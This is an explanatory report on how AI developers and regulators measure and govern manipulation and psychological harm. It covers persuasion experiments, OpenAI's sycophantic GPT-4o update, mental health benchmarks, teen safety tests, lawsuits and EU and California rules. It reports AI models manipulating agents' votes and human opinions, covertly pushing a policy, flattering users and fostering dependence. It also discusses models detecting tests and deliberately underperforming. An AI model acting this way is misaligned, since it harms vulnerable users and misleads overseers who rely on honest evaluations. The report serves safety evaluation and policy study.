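Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose framework has warning lines for persuasion, tested 13 models from Chinese and American developers. In one set of tests, the models tried to influence other AI agents in simulated decisions. The models manipulated votes 65% to 94% of the time, according to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*. In another set, which the lab labels "LLM-to-Human", models argued about controversial topics over several turns and shifted their targets' opinions in 82.2% to 98.8% of cases. The lab doesn't specify in its summary whether these targets were real people or models playing people.

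The lab counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, so high figures don't necessarily mean large shifts. A model that moved everyone by one point on a 100-point scale would score 100%, while a model that converted half its targets and left the rest unmoved would score 50%. The more useful finding is that some smaller models scored higher than larger ones, so a developer can't assume that a generally weaker model is safe on manipulation.

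The lab also used 9,566 records of human behavior to build a training method that teaches models to resist persuasion. This could be valuable as people hand more decisions to AI agents, since an agent that shops for someone will encounter a lot of sales talk, though the method doesn't protect the people themselves from persuasion.

Google's study gives a rough idea of how much results with simulated users differ from results with real people. The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies to simulated users and 30.3% of replies to real people. For the model with only a hidden goal, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. The conditions ranked in the same order in both settings, but the rates were more than twice as high with simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation.

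Using simulation to measure efficacy is even riskier. Google gave each simulated user one of four personalities, and told the most trusting ones that they knew little about the subject and tended to accept the model's advice. If such a user changes its stated view, it may only be following its instructions. Google sensibly used these conversations to count tactics and real people to measure the tactics' effects.

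Using the same AI in several roles can also repeat its mistakes in each role. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that tests 13 models for manipulation over several turns, GPT-4o plays the human user and also judges the conversation. If GPT-4o can't recognize a subtle kind of guilt-tripping, it may miss it in both roles. An AI user also can't suffer real harms, such as losing savings or drifting away from friends.

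A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes, in its assessment of weapons risks, a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The same problem could affect manipulation tests, especially when the simulated user sounds like a chatbot.

Simulation still has the big advantage that nobody gets hurt. Google could give its model more aggressive instructions with simulated users than it ethically could with volunteers. Simulation is probably best for finding out which manipulative tactics a model will use and deciding which versions need testing on real people.

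### AI against champion debaters

Google compared its model with a set of cards, a fairly weak comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with expert human persuaders. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three of the four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner, and then rated it again. Participants were not told whether the partner was human or AI. A typical chat took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

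The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers they used had typically spoken with members of the public about 10,000 times in their careers.

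| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

For the coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

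The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. A company could make its chatbot less persuasive by shortening its replies, but this would also make the chatbot worse at explaining things.

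Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. Lying therefore doesn't seem to make a model much less persuasive, at least within a single conversation, so a persuasion score needs a separate check on honesty.

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser whose firm had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

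The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more likely than the others to give generously from a new £1 bonus.

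### Eight weeks of quiet argument

In all these experiments, people agreed to a conversation in which their partner tried to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot has to find its own opportunities to persuade people. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks.

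After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly told the assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject only where it fit naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Other participants kept the normal assistant for the same eight weeks. Some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

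Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for one open conversation.

This is partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade had seen it mention the subject. The researchers added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the platform to create more openings, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. When the assistant brought up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversations. But people who used the assistant in ways that gave it more openings were no more persuaded.

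Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying this on its customers would have to choose between a weak effect and a real chance of getting caught. They conclude that experiments with a single conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy.

That seems right for a general assistant that covertly promotes a policy, but timing may explain part of the gap between 1 and 21. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many quiet mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found that even strong effects fade a lot over several months. Among people who had given the assistant an opening to raise the subject within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was about two-fifths that of the open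 conversation. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal, because people's own behavior determined who was in that group.

The result also doesn't carry over well to other kinds of manipulation. The assistant had to hide its purpose and stay on the user's topic, but many manipulators only have to hide their purpose. A scammer can bring up investments unprompted, and a companion chatbot can do the same with its relationship with the user.

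### What these experiments can't test

The firmest limit on these tests is ethical. Researchers can't have a model talk volunteers out of their savings or their medication, so Google used made-up funds and supplements. Akbulut and colleagues reply that a low-stakes test is a useful warning because small effects on individuals can add up to large harm across a society. That's fair, although the argument applies better to elections than to a scam that ruins a few thousand people. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, writes that Google is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

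The UK AI Security Institute doesn't release most of the transcripts from the debater study because they often contain personal data, and because someone could use conversations labeled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model.

Most of the conversations were also short. Google measured people's views right after a single chat. The eight-week study lasted longer, but its assistant only gave hints. None of the three studies tested a model that openly tried to influence the same person for weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers should find out whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

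The participants were paid, and some may have changed their answers to please the researchers or finish quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain effects that were still detectable months later. That's a good reply, but it covers only the roughly 2 points that remained. Payment also keeps people in conversations they might otherwise leave. Velez and colleagues paid their participants too, for at least ten conversations a week, and still struggled to expose them to the subject. They recommend that future tests measure how often persuasive content reaches people as well as how well it works.

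It's also unclear how far the results apply to real decisions. King notes that behavior in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it. In Google's own figures, the manipulative model raised the share of people who switched funds by 30 percentage points when the money was imaginary, but raised the share who staked a real dollar by only 10 points. Those measures aren't strictly comparable, but the effect might well shrink further if $10,000 were at stake, because people would have more reason to check the facts or call a relative. The effect could also be larger outside the lab, because a real scammer could choose the most trusting targets instead of a random sample.

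### When does a measured effect become severe harm?

These experiments weaken the argument that manipulation is too hard to measure before release. Three teams measured it with random assignment, comparison groups and thousands of people. Such tests needn't be very expensive either. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour to the people being persuaded, so a half-hour test with 610 participants would cost under £4,000 in wages. Staff and software would cost more, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford them.

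None of the results establishes where severe harm begins, though. Even a model that out-argues world champion debaters wouldn't clearly count as High on OpenAI's retired persuasion scale.

The size of the effect on one person can also be misleading. Suppose a country has 40 million voters, and half of them use the same assistant. If the assistant quietly changes the minds of 1% of its users, it influences 200,000 people. A campaign that persuades 21% of people through open conversations would need to talk to about 950,000 voters to influence as many. The quiet method might be more dangerous in practice, even if it looked harmless in the experiment, because the company already has the audience.

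The assistant might also have no effect, since the margin of error around Velez and colleagues' 1-point estimate runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain. In the same imaginary country, 3.7 points would be 740,000 people. Velez and colleagues also expect the effect to be smaller in a prominent election, where people have firmer opinions than they do about basic income. A larger experiment could narrow the range, but someone would still have to decide how many changed votes count as severe harm, and whether it matters if the assistant used honest arguments.

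The experiments at least give companies something to compare a model with, such as the debaters, the canvassers or the cards. Google must already have some standard, since it reported that Gemini 3 Pro's results weren't near its alert threshold. If Google published that standard, outsiders could check the next model against it.

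## How psychological harm is handled outside the frameworks

A company's product teams, rather than the staff who apply its safety framework, mostly handle reinforced delusions, emotional dependence and self-harm. OpenAI now tests new models for all three and tracks them among ChatGPT's users, but it hasn't published a score at which it would have to hold a model back. Two of the three tests became routine only after April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

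### Where the work happens

Companies' usage policies tell customers what they may not do with a model. These policies help against someone who wants to hurt another person, but not much when the user is being hurt. A man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbors are spying on him hasn't broken any rule, and closing his account wouldn't change what he believes.

Behavior guidelines address psychological harm more directly because they apply to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced additions to the company's Model Spec. Models should support people's real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. But a guideline doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the flattering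 update.

System cards show whether a model follows the guidelines. OpenAI reports these results separately from its framework tests. The preparedness assessment in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers the three Tracked Categories. An earlier card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026), lists the mental health benchmarks under "Health".

After releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how often worrying conversations occur and tries to steer them. In 2025 it said it would start sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently. It has also added break reminders and alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's.

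### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, ten days after removing persuasion from its framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

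OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals", and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a user writes that they have stopped their medication and feel wonderful. They may be more likely to give a thumbs-up to an answer that congratulates them than to one that asks whether their doctor knows. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked good on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

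The update went through several checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Didn't stop the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

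None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. A few testers were uneasy, but the company went ahead with the release because the numbers looked good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, two days after the rollout finished, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about another day. In an earlier explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

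A capability threshold probably wouldn't have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update, because the danger didn't come from greater capability, and OpenAI ran its framework tests only on models that might be at the frontier. OpenAI lacked an ordinary test for a known flaw and said it would add one. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them perfectly. That promise is the closest thing OpenAI has to a framework commitment on psychological harm, but OpenAI made it in a blog post and didn't say how bad a problem must be to block a launch.

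### How many people are affected?

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then. It now has more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
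| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the rates haven't changed since 2025, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. You also can't add up the rows, because one person can show several signs.

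These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of the users counted would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have received good advice. The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI admits. If its detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would come to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% in the first row.

Still, the numbers are large enough that a small effect would matter. If bad answers pushed one in every thousand of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning into serious self-harm, 1,200 people would be harmed. That is close to the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though not in a single incident. The real fraction could be far lower, but it can't be estimated from OpenAI's figures because they cover users' state and not what happens to them afterward.

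### What OpenAI's routine tests show

Along with the estimates, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for future models. Self-harm was already among them. Each test uses difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models tended to handle them badly, and an AI grader checks the answers against detailed written guides. OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations per subject:

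| Subject | August version: acceptable answers | October version: acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |

This big improvement suggests that much of the problem was fixable once OpenAI decided to measure it. But there are reasons to discount the scores a little. OpenAI trained the model with the same kind of guides it used to grade it, so the model may have learned the guides better than it learned to help people. When clinicians reviewed answers, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than from GPT-4o. That is a good result but a smaller improvement, though the comparison is with a different model. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the "acceptable" answers would look wrong to a competent psychiatrist.

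OpenAI also estimated that bad answers in real use had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it didn't give the rates before and after. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad answers.

OpenAI says its emotional reliance test checks that a model's answers don't break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment. The test doesn't measure whether users become attached, so a chatbot could pass on every answer and still become the only thing a lonely person talks to, just by being pleasant and always available.

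In its system card for the next release, GPT-5.1, OpenAI disclosed that the faster version did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October version of GPT-5, though still better than the August one. It released the model anyway. That may well have been the right decision, since the drop was small and these tests use close to worst-case conversations. But although OpenAI ran the test routinely, it had published no rule for how large a drop would be too large.

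More recent results are better. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six test categories for users under 18. The largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, with smaller gains on self-harm and emotional reliance. Astra also did much better in conversations where no single message shows that a person intends harm. One safeguard in that test combines warning signs from separate conversations, which suits problems that build up slowly.

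The October 2026 card for Sol and Luna adds tests in which an AI plays a difficult user and a benchmark called MentalHealthBench. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped OpenAI develop the benchmark, which covers everyday conversations, such as supporting a friend or coping with stress, as well as emergencies. OpenAI has made it public, so other companies can run it on their own models.

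### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic does similar work outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 it published results from three kinds of tests on suicide and self-harm. When a single message made the risk clear, its newest models responded appropriately about 99% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 did so 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

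In the third test, Anthropic had models continue real conversations that earlier versions of Claude had handled badly. Opus 4.5 recovered 70% of the time and Opus 4.1 36%. The gap between 99% and 70% is a good reason to test more than one message, since the people at greatest risk are often deep into a long conversation. OpenAI had acknowledged a few months earlier that its own safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Anthropic's results had no pass mark and are a year old, and it has released several models since.

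xAI measures sycophancy as one of its "concerning propensities". Its report on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, gave a sycophancy rate of roughly 20%, compared with 7% for Grok 4. xAI released the model. Two months later Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, judged Grok unsafe for teenagers, though mainly because of sexual and violent material and poor identification of users under 18.

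### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier?

All the tests above grade what a model writes. To find out how it affects the people who read it, researchers have to follow them over time. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a 2025 trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

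The assigned conditions had fairly modest and mixed effects. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. The clearest pattern was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever group they were in.

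The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but people chose how long to talk. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so we can't conclude from the trial that heavy use causes loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so its results can't establish whether people would have been better off without one.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) later ran larger trials, with more than 3,000 people, that varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with its users. People became most attached to models that did so moderately. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. The trials are better evidence about design because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behavior. They also suggest that a company testing only for extreme clinginess could miss a milder version that may produce more attachment.

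Neither study provides much evidence about severe harm. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, you'd expect one or two such people among 981 participants, and fewer than one with signs of psychosis or mania. Trials like these are useful for studying gradual effects on ordinary users, but to study rare crises, companies have to rely on simulated conversations and on monitoring the hundreds of millions of people who already use the product.

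### What outside testers found

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published an independent test of how AI models respond to users in crisis in August 2026. The lab simulated more than 50,000 conversations, each around 20 messages long, between these users and 77 versions of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic shared anonymized information about how real people discuss mental health with their chatbots, which made the simulated users more realistic.

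Newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes handled ambiguous requests poorly, such as fiction or roleplay about suicide. This is decent evidence that the companies have made progress on psychological harm without including it in their frameworks.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, prompts and settings for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts just before the launch and ran the same prompts again afterward. In October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk". Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the product had failed in five key areas.

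The full assessment, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, is more mixed than the rating. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral to help. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers included each kind of help:

| ChatGPT's answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
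| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is about 20 prompts, which is less likely to be chance. In answers about depression, referrals fell from 63% to 3%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings didn't necessarily cause these changes.

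The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's advice found much of it sound. ChatGPT generally didn't give out self-harm methods or restrictive diet plans, and it refused explicit sexual roleplay. The rating was so harsh largely because the institute requires a model to refer at least 95% of the cases that need referral, and ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. The institute, an outside group, has published a pass mark for psychological harm and OpenAI hasn't, though one can argue that 95% is too strict.

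The alerts to parents also did badly. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no alert arrived. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI responded that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which it told the institute happens about three hours after accounts are linked. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay probably explains only part of the result. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, though this doesn't seem to have softened its verdict.

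The new version handled emotional dependence in nearly the same way as the old one. When a tester said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it accepted the friends' concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI had promised that the teen version wouldn't encourage emotional dependence. ChatGPT reliably suggested telling an adult when another person posed a danger, such as an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the concern was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

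In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found systematic failures across mental health conditions such as anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

### The lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT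 works.

Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from sharing it with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

Florida had sued OpenAI in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to ArcaMax, the complaint alleges a commercial motive, because longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to subscribe. OpenAI also faces roughly a dozen private lawsuits. Most claim, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, that OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously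 sycophantic.

These are all allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, will keep improving them, and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

That average is less reassuring than it seems. In a hypothetical case where 95% of teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other 5% used it for three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. The people most at risk of dependence would be in the 5%, so the distribution would be much more informative than the average.

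### Should this work stay outside the frameworks?

The best argument for the current arrangement is that it lets developers respond quickly. OpenAI fixed the flattering update within days because the people who run ChatGPT were watching how users reacted and didn't need to prove that anyone had suffered severe harm. Many psychological harms appear only when large numbers of people use a product for a long time, so even a strict review before release will miss some of them. Models have also improved a lot since 2025, and Transluce's independent results support this.

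Companies also argue that a framework stays effective if it covers only a few risks. OpenAI's delay of Astra over a listed risk is some indirect evidence for this, and a framework that could stop a release over any bad conversation would probably lose support inside a company. But no company has added psychological harm and reported that it weakened the rest of the framework, so the argument is mostly a prediction.

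OpenAI and xAI each measured a decline on a relevant test and released the model. Because there was no threshold, neither broke a published promise. System cards usefully let outsiders see the numbers, but outsiders had no agreed standard to hold the companies to. The companies' own documents don't supply such a standard, though laws on chatbots may supply part of one.

The evidence on commercial pressure is thinner than the lawsuits suggest. The April update shows that OpenAI let users' approval override its own testers. It doesn't show that OpenAI kept unhappy people talking to sell subscriptions, and the company has since trained its models to discourage emotional reliance, which would seem odd if it wanted only engagement. Better evidence may come from a separate investigation led by New York and California. New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention, according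 to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

There is firmer evidence that information gets lost between parts of a company or its product. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance hadn't reached the people approving the April update. In the teen tests, when a user talked about going four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two answers the user preferred. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, it could correctly state that the user was 13, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version during seven days of testing with about 1,000 prompts. Frameworks usually give the risks they list a single owner with the power to delay a launch, and such an owner might have caught some of these problems.

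A company could get much of the benefit without deciding how much psychological harm counts as severe. It could publish a rule that a new default model must not do significantly worse than the model it replaces on tests for self-harm, delusions and emotional reliance, unless senior staff publicly explain the exception. OpenAI already runs old and new models on the same tests, so the rule would add little work. GPT-5.1 might still have passed, depending on how OpenAI defined "significantly", but OpenAI would have had to choose the margin before seeing the score.

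## What the law requires companies to cover

European Union rules require companies to assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation, but California's main AI safety law doesn't. Neither requires every company to assess psychological harm to users, although the EU rules direct companies to consider it. Governments have mostly dealt with that harm through separate laws on chatbots.

### How manipulation got onto the EU's list

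The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Systemic risks can affect public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These categories are broad and give a developer little guidance on what to test.

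The Code of Practice supplies the details. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. The text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a process for companies that sign:

1. The company always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.
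2. It lists other risks that the model could pose to health, safety, security, rights or society, and works out which of them are systemic.
3. For every risk from either step, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is.
4. It compares the results with criteria in its framework, allowing a safety margin. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess before it goes ahead.

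For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. A signatory therefore can't drop manipulation because it fails a test the company set itself, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The definition emphasizes conversations with several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

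The word "or" makes this definition broader than Google's threshold, which refers to changes in beliefs and behavior. Convincing millions of people of a false story could count even if none of them acts on it. But the definition doesn't explain "distortion", so companies have to decide for themselves how to tell a distorting campaign from a forceful but honest one.

"Strategic" and "targeting" also suggest that someone has a plan. A chatbot that has learned to make users feel guilty about logging off might affect a large population without anyone planning to target those users. You could argue that the model is pursuing a strategy, but a company could also reasonably argue that the case should be excluded.

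Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft of the Code that made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. The final Code mentions democratic processes in its definition of manipulation and again among the examples for step 2.

### Could the EU procedure reach psychological harm?

Step 2 could cover psychological harm, because "public mental health" is one of the examples that signatories must draw on when they list possible risks. A company therefore can't claim that it never thought of the risk. It also has to consider serious incidents and whatever it learns from monitoring its products. OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning each week, and it would find it hard to justify leaving those figures out.

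A listed risk counts as systemic only if it can spread at scale, has a significant impact on the EU market, and is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A popular chatbot easily has enough users for a risk to spread at scale. If 100 million people in the EU used ChatGPT each week and OpenAI's 2025 rates applied to them, about 70,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

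The condition about capabilities gives a company its best argument for excluding the risk. A fairly weak model can agree with a deluded person, so the company could argue that the danger isn't specific to frontier capabilities. The chairs who led the drafting of the chapter would probably have some sympathy with this argument, because in a statement published with the Code they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to those capabilities.

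I think the opposite argument is at least as good.

Features such as a long memory, a convincing voice and a good sense of the user's mood can keep someone talking to a chatbot for months. These features are recent and improve with each generation. The Code also lists the number of users and a tendency to manipulate as sources of systemic risk. In doubtful cases, signatories are to interpret its lists in good faith, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm.

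So a signatory probably has to consider mass psychological harm, but can probably still exclude it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for records of the company's key decisions, but the public may never see them. An August 2025 version of METR's template for developers has a better approach, in which the company explains in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one.

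If a company did include psychological harm, the Code would give it more freedom than it has with manipulation, because the company could use other criteria if capability tiers didn't suit the risk. A rule that a new model must not do worse than its predecessor on tests for self-harm and delusions might well qualify.

Companies may also have to report harm to a single person. Signatories have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). It is hard to show that a model led to the harm, especially when the person was already ill.

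### Who signed, and what the AI Office can do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral have signed the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign the Code.

Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, and it must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Kodama and Chen cite Commission guidelines that suggest a gap analysis, in which a company compares its measures with those in the Code. According to the guidelines, companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta could therefore leave manipulation out of its published framework, but it would probably have to explain the omission to the AI Office.

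The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could therefore decide that a signatory's tests for manipulation were too weak, even if the company had produced every document the Code requires.

Companies have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026, it appears to have announced no fine or formal decision over a missing risk category. Four months is a short time to build a case, so the lack of announced action is weak evidence of how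 strict the AI Office will be.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to check everything. The drafting chairs warned in 2025 that it needed many more technical experts, and recommended 100 people for its AI safety unit. Judging a manipulation test requires knowledge of psychology and statistics as well as AI, and the same unit also has to assess risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control.

### California's shorter list

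California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires some developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and at least one model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The law firm Freshfields describes the law as pared back from an earlier, more ambitious bill.

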